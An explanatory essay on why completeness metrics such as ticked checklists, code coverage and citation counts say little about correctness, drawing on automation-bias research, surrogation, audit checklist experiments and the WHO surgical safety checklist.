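# Completeness metrics that human overseers read as signs of correctness

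## What a completeness metric can and cannot tell an overseer

People who check others' work often see a measure of how complete it is. A programmer sees what percentage of a program its tests run, a surgeon sees a checklist with every item ticked, and a reader of an AI system's answer sees a number of citations. The measure can be high while the work is wrong. Suppose a purchasing manager wants to know which of two suppliers will cost less over five years, and asks for a report that meets eight requirements, among them that it cover both suppliers and include servicing. The report arrives with all eight ticked, but its writer has misread the first supplier's service charge of $6,000 a quarter as $6,000 a year. With the purchase price of $40,000, the five-year total comes to $70,000 instead of the correct $160,000, so the report recommends this supplier over a rival who would have charged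 $100,000. Every tick is accurate, because the report does include servicing, though with the wrong figure.

The row of ticks is a completeness metric, which measures how much of a list, a program or a set of claims someone has dealt with, but not whether they dealt with it correctly. Code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that run during its tests, is another. Correctness is whether the work does or says what it should, judged by a standard independent of the metric, here the supplier's price list. The manager is the overseer, the person who must accept, reject or correct work done by someone or something else. Reliance means acting on work or advice without confirming for oneself that it is right. A manager who signs the contract because of the report is relying on it, and would still be relying on it if the figures had been correct.

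An overseer relies on a system appropriately when they accept its correct work and reject its incorrect work. Accepting incorrect work is over-reliance, and rejecting correct work is under-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 papers that tried to measure appropriate reliance in people who receive advice from AI systems, and they warn against measuring it by how often people agree with the system. Someone who accepts every recommendation from a highly accurate system will perform well without distinguishing correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Trust questionnaires don't measure appropriate reliance either, because people can act on the output of a system they distrust. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, who were mostly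 nurses, reported lower trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

### How far a full display should move an overseer

How strongly a full display supports the conclusion that work is correct depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the rate of full displays among correct work divided by the rate among incorrect work. A full display is good evidence of correctness when the ratio is well above 1 and no evidence when it is exactly 1.

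In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 reports are correct, and the all-ticked display appears on 95% of the correct reports and 80% of the incorrect ones. This gives the following counts.

| Display | Correct | Incorrect | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every box ticked | 665 | 240 | 905 | 73.5% |
| At least one gap | 35 | 60 | 95 | 36.8% |
| All reports | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 70% |

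Before looking at the display, an overseer should give any one report a 70% chance of being right. Seeing every box ticked should raise that to only about 73.5%, while seeing a gap should lower it to about 37%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the table. The overseer starts with the odds of correctness before seeing the display, 700 to 300 or 2.33, and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. For a full display the ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.80, about 1.19, so the odds rise to 2.77 and the probability is 73.5%. For a display with a gap the ratio is 0.05 divided by 0.20, or 0.25, so the odds fall to 0.58 and the probability is 36.8%.

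A gap in this checklist is therefore much stronger evidence than a full set of ticks, because full displays are so common. The two updated probabilities, weighted by how often each display occurs, must average 70%, the original probability, so the probability after a display that occurs nine times in ten cannot be far from 70%. With 905 full displays and only 700 correct reports, it could not exceed 700/905, or 77%, even if every correct report were fully ticked. A full display would need a likelihood ratio of a little over 8 to raise an overseer's probability from 70% to 95%. If 95% of correct reports are fully ticked, that ratio requires that no more than about 12% of incorrect reports are.

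The checklist can still help an overseer choose which reports to examine. An overseer with time to examine 95 reports would find 60 wrong ones by picking those with gaps, but only about 25 by picking at random from the fully ticked pile. However, the fully ticked pile holds 240 of the 300 wrong reports, so an overseer who accepts every fully ticked report and sends back the rest will accept 80% of the wrong ones. If the overseer sees only the checklist, the errors in those reports are silent defects, meaning errors that pass every check the overseer sees.

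If the all-ticked display had also appeared on 95% of the incorrect reports, the ratio would be 1. Of the 950 reports with a full display, 665 (70%) would be correct, and of the 50 with a gap, 35 (also 70%) would be correct, so neither a full display nor a gap should change an overseer's estimate of whether a report is correct.

Psychologists have found that people make less extreme judgments when they see irrelevant information alongside relevant information, which is called the dilution effect. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013) traces the idea to a 1981 paper by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley and cites later work that found the same effect in auditors' assessments of fraud risk. The 2013 paper studies a checklist that records whether a company's accounts contain every required item, but not whether the accounting methods are appropriate.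 It found that auditors who used the checklist were more lenient towards aggressive accounting. By this reasoning, an overseer with a well-founded suspicion could become less suspicious after seeing a row of ticks unrelated to it.

The ratio can also fall below 1, as it would if careful workers left a box empty whenever they could not confirm an item while careless ones ticked everything. If the rates in the example were swapped, so that 80% of correct reports and 95% of incorrect ones came fully ticked, a full display would lower the chance of correctness from 70% to about 66%, and a gap would raise it to about 90%. An overseer who treated every gap as a bad sign would then send back the reports most likely to be correct. Whether a gap suggests a correct or an incorrect report depends on why workers leave gaps.

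This arithmetic needs two rates that overseers seldom have and cannot get from the ticks. Someone has to check a batch of past work against an independent standard and count how often full displays appear among the right reports and among the wrong ones. Even then, the rates hold only for the mix of errors in that batch. The purchasing manager's checklist would expose a missing supplier but never a misread service charge. If writers stop leaving things out but still misread price lists, a larger share of the wrong reports will have full displays, and the ratio will move towards 1. Rewarding ticks could have the same effect, because ticking a box is often easier than getting its contents right.

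### Information, judgment and checking

A completeness metric raises three separate questions: whether it is informative, whether it changes an overseer's judgment, and whether it changes how much the overseer checks. The first is about the work, and a researcher can answer it by counting, without involving an overseer. The other two are about people, and their answers can differ. An overseer might look less closely and reach the same verdict, or look just as closely and still give the ticks too much weight. Evidence about one of these questions is easy to mistake for evidence about another.

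In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with prepared responses from a fictitious language model called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether the response included an explanation and whether it included clickable sources. They separately measured participants' confidence, their reliance on right answers, their reliance on wrong answers and their clicks on the sources. When sources were present, participants reported more confidence in their answers but relied less on Theta's wrong answers. If the researchers had measured only confidence, they might have concluded that sources make people more credulous.

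*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues on dashboards for selecting job candidates. Dashboards that condensed the information heavily led people to verify the AI system's recommendations less, but their decisions were no worse. So a drop in checking is not a failure in itself. Overseers have limited time, and a metric helps them if it lets them spend less of it checking sound work. Checking less is a problem when the reason is a metric whose likelihood ratio is close to 1.

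Who fills in the list also matters. An overseer who works through a checklist has at least had to consider each item, and may learn much more than the ticks record. The risk is that they tick items without thinking carefully about them. Van Rinsum and colleagues argue that a checklist lets auditors reach an opinion on the accounting methods without much mental effort. An overseer who receives a completed list has not yet examined any of the work. The ticks are someone else's claim, possibly that of the person or system whose work is under review, and their value depends on how that party decided when to tick.

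Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) mentions a study of cockpit checklists that offers a rough comparison. In the study, 25% of pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment. The article treats the difference as a sign that automation creates new kinds of error. It gives neither the number of crews nor the circumstances of the shutdowns, so the size of the difference deserves little weight.

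### Automation bias

Much of what researchers know about overseers who receive ready-made answers comes from work on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid even when better evidence contradicts it, or to miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. In one of the founding experiments, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students use a simple flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, while also pressing the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight trials of just over eight minutes each.

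Half the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty advice, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events, and on six others it made a recommendation that the instruments clearly contradicted.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, covers the same experiment. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Failing to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it is an omission error. Students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong recommendations (65%). Doing what the aid recommends without checking it against other information, or in spite of that information, is a commission error. Only one student made no commission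 errors, and 23% made all six.

Over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 on average, and those without it to 83.68. The published abstract reports that the students without the aid outperformed those who had it, but this is true only of the twelve events on which the aid failed. Students with the aid gave about six fewer correct responses on those twelve events and about eleven more on the other 88. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it fails and how much the failures matter.

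The students with the aid underestimated it, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Their errors were associated with a belief that the aid made them more accurate and took some of the responsibility off them. Professional pilots showed a similar gap between what they thought and what they did. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, but in a questionnaire afterwards they answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

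Omission errors are the closer parallel for completeness metrics. When every box is ticked, nothing on the display is flagged, and an overseer who stops there will miss whatever the list does not cover. The parallel is limited, because the students were steering while they monitored, and a gauge corrected itself after ten seconds if nobody pressed the button, whereas a manager usually has hours to examine a report. The aid also recommended specific actions, which a coverage percentage does not.

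Asking people to check did not help much. In a second experiment in the same report, with 144 students, Skitka tried adding a second crew member, telling participants that they must verify every directive, and showing the word "Verify" beside each one. None of these significantly reduced either kind of error. Explaining the two kinds of error to participants in advance reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors.

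Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies of people working with AI systems, published from 2015 to 2025, with a total of 19,774 participants. Most report some over-reliance on wrong advice. One of the largest effects comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these figures to practice, because the system was simulated.

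Romeo and Conti cite three studies that found no automation bias, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, by Selten and colleagues, and by Bashkirova and Krpan. Their results were better explained by people following advice when it fits what they already believe. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with automation bias and four without. All four without it tested experts on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine with it used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether an offender would reoffend, and the survey suggests that many of these participants had no reason to review the recommendations properly.

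Automation bias therefore looks like a real tendency whose size varies a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches much the same view, and names the task, the interface and accountability as factors that appear to affect it. The 41% and 65% from the flight simulator are poor guides to what a professional overseer would do with something at stake. But expertise is only a partial defence. Even the most experienced radiologists, working on a familiar kind of task, got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

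Studies of automation bias often don't establish whether people failed to look at the contrary evidence or looked and followed the machine anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of the subject, uses "weak automation bias" for the failure to look and "strong automation bias" for following the system while aware of readily accessible evidence against it. The two probably need different remedies, since one is a failure of checking and the other a failure of judgment. Putting the price list one click away might help a manager who never opened it, but it would do little for one who had read it and trusted the ticks more.

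### Surrogation

Accounting researchers have described a related mistake, in which people treat a measure as if it were the thing it stands for. For example, a company that wants satisfied customers may measure satisfaction with a survey, and its managers may then pursue the survey score as though it were satisfaction itself. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) named this mistake surrogation in *Lost in Translation*. They explain it by attribute substitution, a psychological tendency to answer an easier related question in place of a hard one, often without noticing. An overseer may make the same substitution with a completeness metric, because establishing whether a report is right can take days, while seeing whether all its boxes are ticked takes a glance.

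Choi and colleagues ran two experiments on how pay affects surrogation. People paid on a single measure of a strategic goal showed more surrogation than people paid on several measures of the same goal. Self-interest does not fully explain this, because surrogation persisted when the researchers removed the incentive, and also when they changed the pay so that maximising the measure cost participants money. Later work by Black, Meservy, Tayler and Williams found surrogation in managers who received a measure with no pay attached to it. Their position is closer to that of an overseer, who usually gets no bonus for a full checklist.

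The finding about several measures supports using longer lists only if the items can fail separately. All eight ticks on the purchasing report came from one writer working from one reading of the price list, and the same writer could have added eight more with the total still wrong. In a later study, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found that managers who had chosen the strategy themselves surrogated less, perhaps because they had already thought about what the measures were for. An overseer who receives both the work and the checklist from someone else has had no occasion to do that.

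Surrogation and automation bias can both lead an overseer to wrongly accept work, and one way to tell them apart is to ask the overseer what the metric means. The pilots who shut down a sound engine knew, when asked, that a warning message was not a fire. A surrogating manager would be less likely to distinguish a metric from what it stands for, so a reminder that ticks are not proof would at least tell them something new. It is unclear how common surrogation is among overseers, because the experiments involved managers pursuing a company's strategy rather than people deciding whether to accept someone else's finished work.

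## Audit checklists and the judgment of auditors

An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances truly and fairly. Audit firms give their staff checklists for confirming that the accounts contain everything the accounting standards require. Auditors must also judge whether the methods behind the figures are appropriate, which a checklist cannot settle. When the European Commission consulted on audit policy in 2010, some businesses complained that auditors were concentrating on checklists to satisfy inspectors, and that audits were turning into compliance reviews. Van Rinsum and colleagues cite this complaint as a reason for their experiment. They designed their checklist to carry no information about the question the auditors had to answer, so the experiment comes close to a pure test of a completeness metric.

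### The disclosure checklist experiment

The participants were 55 auditors at two Dutch offices of one of the Big Four, the world's four largest accounting firms. Most were staff or senior staff, and they had about five years' experience on average. Each played the external auditor of a fictitious company, read two short cases with extracts from its draft accounts, and rated an accounting treatment in each case from 0 (fully unacceptable) to 10 (fully acceptable). The researchers designed both treatments to be aggressive, meaning that each pushed the reported profit in a convenient direction without explicitly breaking any accounting standard.

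In the first case, the company carried a patent on its books at €12 million. Sales of the product had fallen sharply, and the company had to reduce the patent's value to either €11 million, the amount a sale would bring after costs, or €9 million, the value of continuing to use the patent. Management chose the lower figure and so booked a loss of €3 million instead of €1 million. In 2008 it had used the sale value. Management had already missed its profit target and its bonus for the year, so a larger loss would do the managers little harm, and it would make later years look better.

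In the second case, a company that was struggling to meet the conditions of a bank loan had a six-year contract to build a terminal. For two years it had reported no profit on the contract because it could not reliably estimate the outcome. In the third year management said it could now do so, and booked revenue of €33.75 million against costs of €22.5 million, a profit of €11.25 million. Management still relied on the original cost estimate of €100 million, although costs in both earlier years had exceeded the plan. A court had also provisionally allowed a €5 million claim against the company.

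Before giving their ratings, 27 of the auditors had to complete a checklist for each case, while the other 28 gave their ratings straight after reading the case. The checklist had 14 items for the patent and 11 for the contract, which the researchers took from a list that auditors use in practice. The accounts in both cases contained every relevant item. For example, one question on the patent list was whether the accounts disclosed which of the two values the company had used. They did, so the correct answer was "yes" whether or not the choice was defensible.

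Auditors who had completed the checklist rated the patent treatment 6.22 on average, compared with 4.25 among those who had not. (The text of the 2013 working paper gives 4.21 for the second figure, but its table gives 4.25, which agrees with the averages of the separate groups.) For the construction contract, the averages were 5.78 and 4.21. Both differences are statistically significant (p = 0.001 and p = 0.002). In both cases, the average was above the midpoint of the scale for checklist users and below it for the others.

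Neither case had a single correct answer, so the experiment can't show that the checklist users were wrong, but it does show that their ratings depended on who had hired the auditor, which should have made no difference. Both groups read the same accounts, with the same disclosures, so the checklist could at most have drawn attention to those disclosures. That might have raised ratings, since full disclosure lets readers see which method a company used and allow for it, but the ratings should then have risen about equally whoever had hired the auditor.

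### Who hired the auditor

Large Dutch companies have a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which oversees it, and either may hire the auditor. The researchers told about half the participants that the management board had hired them, and the rest that an independent audit committee of supervisory board members had. They did not tell the participants what either client wanted to hear.

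| Client | Case | Without checklist | With checklist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management board | Patent | 3.77 | 6.93 | 3.16 |
| Management board | Contract | 3.69 | 6.57 | 2.88 |
| Audit committee | Patent | 4.67 | 5.46 | 0.79 |
| Audit committee | Contract | 4.67 | 4.92 | 0.25 |

Almost all of the effect in the overall averages came from the auditors working for management. The two differences among the committee's auditors are small enough to be chance, because each group had only 13 to 15 people and their ratings varied widely.

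Without a checklist, management's auditors were, if anything, stricter than the committee's auditors. They were also less willing to call the accounting ethical, averaging 3.38 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.30 for the committee's auditors. This difference disappeared among auditors who used a checklist.

Van Rinsum and colleagues attribute the pattern to acceptability bias, a tendency to reach conclusions that will please whoever one answers to. They argue that professional training usually restrains this tendency, but a satisfactory checklist gives the auditor a respectable reason to approve what the client has proposed. An auditor who answers to an independent committee has less use for such a reason. They draw on an experiment by Kadous, Kennedy and Peecher (2003), who found that auditors leaned further towards a client's preferred method when they could still see themselves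 as objective.

The auditors do not seem to have noticed any of this. In a questionnaire afterwards, all four groups tended to agree that they had looked very critically at the accounts, with no significant difference between groups. Management's auditors mostly disagreed that they had given some thought to who appointed and paid them. A firm that relied on its auditors' self-reports would not have known that the checklist was affecting them.

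### Completing the list and reading its score

On average, the auditors marked 2.15 of the 14 patent items and 2.78 of the 11 contract items as not disclosed, although some of these items did not apply to the company. If the auditors had treated the list as a score, those who marked more items as not disclosed should have rated the accounting as less acceptable, but the researchers found no significant correlation between the two. This suggests that completing the list influenced the auditors more than its result did.

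There is little evidence for that, however. With 27 completed lists, a correlation below about 0.38 would not have been statistically significant, so a moderate one could have been missed. The lists were also mostly full, so they don't show how an auditor would have reacted to one with many gaps.

If the effect comes from completing a list, it may not carry over to an overseer who receives one already completed, like the purchasing manager with eight ticked requirements. The experiment did not test auditors in this position. It also had no group that spent the same time on an unrelated task, so the effect of answering questions about disclosure is hard to separate from the effect of doing a few minutes of routine work. In the published version, the researchers say they decided against a filler task because it might have bored or distracted people. They add that extra time with the case should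 have encouraged deeper thought, which would have worked against their result, and that time alone cannot explain why the client mattered.

*Disclosure Checklists and Auditors’ Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (Van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2018) appeared in the *European Accounting Review* five years after the working paper. The 2013 paper had tested two predictions: that a disclosure checklist makes auditors more lenient in general, which it attributed to automation bias, and that the effect is stronger when management is the client. The 2018 paper centres on the second prediction. Its abstract attributes the result to "a less critical state of mind" and does not mention automation bias. The experiment and the counts of items marked missing are the same, but the published notes add that the counts fall to 1.67 and 1.81 when inapplicable items are excluded. The auditors had therefore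 ticked at least 84% of each list on average. A new analysis in the notes compared completely positive lists with those containing at least one "no" and found only small differences.

The later framing fits the figures better, because a general effect of checklists should have appeared among the committee's auditors too. The "state of mind" is still inferred from the ratings, since the auditors reported being equally critical with and without the list. In a 2017 Rotterdam School of Management article for a wider audience, van Rinsum described the finding more broadly, as a "box-ticking mentality" that checklists encourage, especially in auditors who answer to management. The article recommends prompting auditors to expect mistakes and to consider why managers might have made them, and giving audit committees more influence. The experiment supports the second recommendation more directly,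 because it varied the client but did not test any prompts. As the article acknowledges, the experiment also used only one sample from one firm in one region.

### Questionnaires about fraud

Auditors also use checklists to assess the risk of fraud, meaning deliberate misstatement in the accounts. These list warning signs, or red flags, such as executive pay that depends on aggressive accounting, high turnover among senior managers or a looming bankruptcy. Unlike the disclosure checklist, a fraud checklist contains relevant information, since a company with many red flags is more likely to be fraudulent than one with few. The completed checklist is a completeness metric in a narrower sense, because it records that the auditor considered every listed sign but not whether the auditor drew the right conclusion.

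Pincus (1989) compared auditors who used a red-flag questionnaire with auditors who did not, on one case with fraud and one without. The questionnaire had no significant effect on assessments of the honest company, but in the fraud case, auditors who used it rated the risk lower than those who did not. Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, the source of this account, also reports Pincus's explanation. Auditors with the questionnaire may have considered fewer of the relevant facts. They may also have weighed good and bad signs more evenly, while auditors without it concentrated on the bad ones.

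Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, found an effect in the same direction, using a case that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had pursued as fraud. They asked 69 auditors to assess the risk and design audit procedures. Some auditors had a standard risk checklist and some had none. Separately, some had a standard audit program, a ready-made list of procedures, and others had to write their own. Auditors with the checklist assessed the risk as lower than those without it. Auditors with the standard program designed less effective plans than those who wrote their own, judged against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated, and were no more willing to consult fraud specialists.

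Because the company had committed fraud, lower risk ratings were less accurate, which makes this firmer evidence of harm than a change in ratings of two ambiguous cases. But Asare and Wright found no association between how high auditors rated the risk and how effective their planned procedures were, so higher ratings would not have improved the plans. Auditors who rated the risk higher did want to consult specialists more, so the checklist may have caused some harm by making consultation seem unnecessary.

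A low rating can also affect work later in the audit. *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism* reports an experiment in which researchers predisposed some auditors to a low fraud risk assessment. Those auditors were less sceptical during fieldwork than auditors with no information about the risk. If a checklist lowers the first assessment, auditors may therefore be less suspicious when they start collecting evidence.

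In a third experiment, Eining, Jones and Loebbecke (1997, *Reliance on Decision Aids*) tested how well auditors could distinguish situations with different levels of fraud risk. Each auditor had either no aid, a checklist, a statistical model that suggested an assessment, or an expert system designed to engage its users and so make them more willing to rely on it. The checklist users did no better than the auditors without an aid. Those with the statistical model did better than both groups, and those with the expert system did best. The expert system's users were also more consistent in choosing what audit action to take next.

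### Irrelevant facts and the dilution effect

In the experiment, Wood tried to explain the lower assessments in fraud cases by the dilution effect. Hackenbrack (1992) had provided an early demonstration of the effect in auditors, who made less extreme assessments of a company's exposure to fraud when they also received extraneous facts about it, according to *An examination of the factors that influence an auditor’s decision* (Hayes, 2006). Experience seems to help, since Shelton (1999) found dilution in senior auditors, who rank below managers, but not in managers and partners.

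In Wood's proposed mechanism, an auditor compares the client with a mental picture of a typical fraudulent company, and each matching feature raises the suspected risk. A feature that doesn't match should lower the risk only if it is evidence of honesty, such as a strong and independent board. An auditor who only sorts features into matches and mismatches will also count irrelevant facts as mismatches, and so underestimate the risk. A list of red flags encourages this sorting because it itself describes the typical fraudulent company.

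Wood gave 140 senior auditors from the Big Four a case about a small publisher of college textbooks. In the high-risk version, much of the managers' pay depended on aggressive sales goals, and the chairman's family held four of the seven board seats. In the low-risk version, managers received fixed salaries and six of the seven directors came from outside. Half the auditors also read six irrelevant facts scattered through the case, such as the company dropping one of its eleven paid holidays and paying less property tax after a change in local rates. Nine audit partners and managers had confirmed in advance that these facts had little or no bearing on fraud. About half the auditors completed a red-flag questionnaire as they read. All then rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 (much lower than normal) to 9 (much higher than normal), with the following averages.

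| Company | Evidence | With questionnaire | Without questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Relevant facts only | 7.00 | 6.07 |
| High risk | Irrelevant facts added | 6.50 | 6.60 |
| Low risk | Relevant facts only | 5.58 | 5.61 |
| Low risk | Irrelevant facts added | 4.82 | 5.37 |

The irrelevant facts lowered the ratings of questionnaire users by an average of 0.63, while the other auditors' ratings rose slightly, by 0.15. When Wood later asked the auditors about the irrelevant facts one by one, they rated these facts as having almost no effect on the risk of fraud. So if the facts influenced the questionnaire users, it was not because the users considered details such as a lost holiday to be evidence of honesty.

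Wood concludes that the questionnaire impaired judgment even in the high-risk setting, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. The difference in dilution has a one-tailed p-value of 0.040, which would be about 0.08 on the usual two-tailed test. In the high-risk case, half of this difference comes from an unexplained rise in ratings among auditors without the questionnaire. More importantly, when the evidence contained no irrelevant facts, questionnaire users rated the high-risk company higher than the other auditors did, and adding those facts only brought the two groups level. Averaged over both kinds of evidence, questionnaire users rated the high-risk company about 1.5 points above the low-risk one, compared with about 0.8 points for the other auditors. The questionnaire may therefore have helped auditors tell the companies apart, although with samples of this size the difference could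 be due to chance.

Wood's results therefore don't reproduce the lower ratings that Pincus, and Asare and Wright, found in fraud cases. The results may differ because the files of a real company contain far more irrelevant material than a case that takes 25 minutes to read. If irrelevant facts make a questionnaire harmful instead of helpful, the harm should be greatest where there are the most of them. Nobody has tested this by varying how much irrelevant material auditors receive with and without a list.

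### How well the explanations fit

With a disclosure checklist, the ticks would be the diluting information, but dilution should only pull ratings towards the middle of the scale. In the Dutch experiment, management's auditors rated the patent 1.23 points below the midpoint without a checklist and 1.93 points above it with one. Dilution could explain only part of that difference.

Another explanation is that auditors with a checklist attend only to what is on it. This is plausible when auditors apply a standard list to an unusual fraud, and it matches one of Pincus's conjectures. In *Identifying Auditor Stopping Rules in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, White and Harding describe the related problem of how auditors decide that they have enough evidence. An auditor can stop at the end of a list, or can build a mental model of the client and stop when nothing in it remains unexplained. A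 list gives auditors a clear and defensible place to stop, but that place is the same for every client, even an unusual one.

White and Harding asked experienced auditors to think aloud while identifying the main risks at a client. Those who relied more on a mental model tended to identify the risks better, although they had not collected noticeably different evidence. Their advantage apparently came from how they interpreted the evidence, which would explain how an auditor could look at every item on a questionnaire and still underestimate the fraud.

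Of the three accounts, a ready justification best fits the Dutch results. It explains why the disclosure checklist had so much more effect on management's auditors, which narrow attention does not, since both groups worked through the same items. It applies less clearly to the fraud questionnaires, because those studies did not vary whom the auditor had to please. Earlier work on clients suggests that pressure to please them affects auditors' judgment, but only under some conditions. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found that auditors were readier to accept a company's aggressive accounting when the company had hired them than when an outside investor had. Koch, Weber and Wüstemann (2012) found no general effect of the client's identity, but did find one among auditors who felt strong pressure to keep the client. A completed checklist may be another condition under which this pressure affects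 auditors' judgment.

### Checklists that improved audit work

Other experiments have found that lists help auditors. Bierstaker and Thibodeau (2006) gave some auditors a questionnaire about internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and theft, and those auditors identified more weaknesses than auditors without it. Bonner, Libby and Nelson (1996) found that auditors estimated probabilities better with a checklist that helped them recall what they already knew. Alon and Dwyer (2010), in *The impact of groups and decision aid reliance on fraud risk assessment*, found that groups with a list of fraud risk factors made better decisions, even though they relied on it less.

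Boritz and Timoshenko (2014), in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, reviewed this research and argued that critics had generalised from a poor way of using checklists. In the unfavourable fraud studies, individual auditors filled in a generic list and then combined the answers using their own judgment. Boritz and Timoshenko recommend fitting the list to the client and the task, and using a formal model to turn the answers into an assessment. The results of Eining and colleagues fit this argument well, since auditors with a statistical model did better than those with only a checklist. Alon and Dwyer's findings on groups fit it in part, because discussion may correct some of the errors one person makes in combining the answers.

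Their argument doesn't cover the disclosure checklist, however. None of its answers were relevant to the accounting method, so no formula for combining them would have improved a judgment about it. A checklist seems to help when it covers what the auditor is judging. The internal control questionnaire prompted auditors to look for weaknesses, and the researchers then counted the weaknesses they found. A list with good items is almost certain to help with that. The disclosure checklist would presumably have helped auditors find missing disclosures in the same way, but the researchers asked about the accounting method instead.

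Fraud questionnaires fall between these two. Their items are relevant to the final judgment, but an auditor still has to decide how much each one matters and whether something outside the list matters more, which may be why their record is so mixed. A list that makes auditors think about the right question can help them resist a client's wishes. Lowe and Reckers (2000) had auditors consider the harm that could follow from a favourable opinion, which made them more willing to insist that a client write down obsolete stock despite its explicit objections. Unlike a page of satisfied disclosure requirements, that aid gave auditors reasons to doubt the accounts rather than accept them.

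These experiments also had auditors use aids that they might have neglected at work. Most auditors ignored White and Harding's optional checklist, and a few used it for review at the end. Hayes describes other studies in which people were reluctant to accept an aid's output, in one case because they were overconfident in their own judgment. In Hayes's own experiment, with 132 senior auditors, those who found a fraud aid useful relied on it more. Auditors may therefore be less affected by a checklist when they are free to ignore it, though they will also miss its benefits. Firms remove that freedom when they make completion compulsory, perhaps to have a documented defence if someone sues.

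### Forms and tests that someone else prepared

Auditors filled in all of the lists discussed so far themselves. More recent research is closer to the situation of an overseer who receives a document that is already filled in. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy* reports an experiment in which audit staff rated a client's risks for the current year, some using working papers prefilled with last year's ratings and others using papers without them. Staff with the prefilled papers were less accurate at identifying which risks had changed, a result that replicated earlier findings. A prefilled form looks complete before the auditor has done anything, and an old rating stays in place unless the auditor finds a reason to change it.

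Auditors now also inherit software. They often build data analytic tests for a client, such as a program that compares its sales with other financial data and industry trends, and pass them on to whoever takes over the audit. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes a 2025 study by Li, Gold, Brazel and Leiby of how inheriting a test affects auditors' work. The researchers gave 173 audit practitioners a scenario in which such a test had found the sales figures consistent except for one section of data that could indicate fraud. They asked some participants to imagine that they had developed the test, and others that they had inherited it.

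Among auditors who had developed the test, 54% judged that more work was needed and took the matter to a supervisor or to the company's management, compared with 26% of those who had inherited it. Both groups could see the same warning, so the defect was not silent. The auditors who inherited the test may have felt less responsible for its output, or understood too little about it to know what an inconsistency meant. Too much trust in the test does not necessarily explain the difference, because an auditor who trusted it completely should have pursued the one result that looked wrong.

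A third group inherited the test with a detailed memo about how its author had developed it, but only 34% of them followed up the warning. The researchers recommend such memos as a cheap improvement. If the three groups were about equal in size, though, only about five more people followed up the warning in this group than in the group that inherited the test without a memo.

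## Surgical checklists: recorded completion and patient outcomes

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidelines for safe surgery, and researchers at the Harvard School of Public Health and elsewhere turned them into a 19-item checklist for the operating room. Hospitals in many countries now use it, and some must publish how often they complete it. The managers and ministry officials who read these completion rates did not see the operations themselves.

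### What the team has to do

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) lists the items in each of the checklist's three stages. At the first stage, sign in, which takes place before the anaesthetic, at least a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm aloud that the patient has verified their identity, the procedure and their consent, and that the site is marked. They also confirm that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working, and review the patient's allergies, airway and risk of heavy bleeding.

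Time out comes just before the first incision and involves everyone in the room. Team members introduce themselves by name and role, confirm the patient and procedure again, and check that any antibiotics were given within the past hour and that the right scans are on display. The surgeon reviews the critical steps, the likely duration and the expected blood loss, and the anaesthetists and nurses raise their own concerns. Sign out takes place before the patient leaves the room. A nurse confirms the needle, sponge and instrument counts and the labels on any specimens, and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

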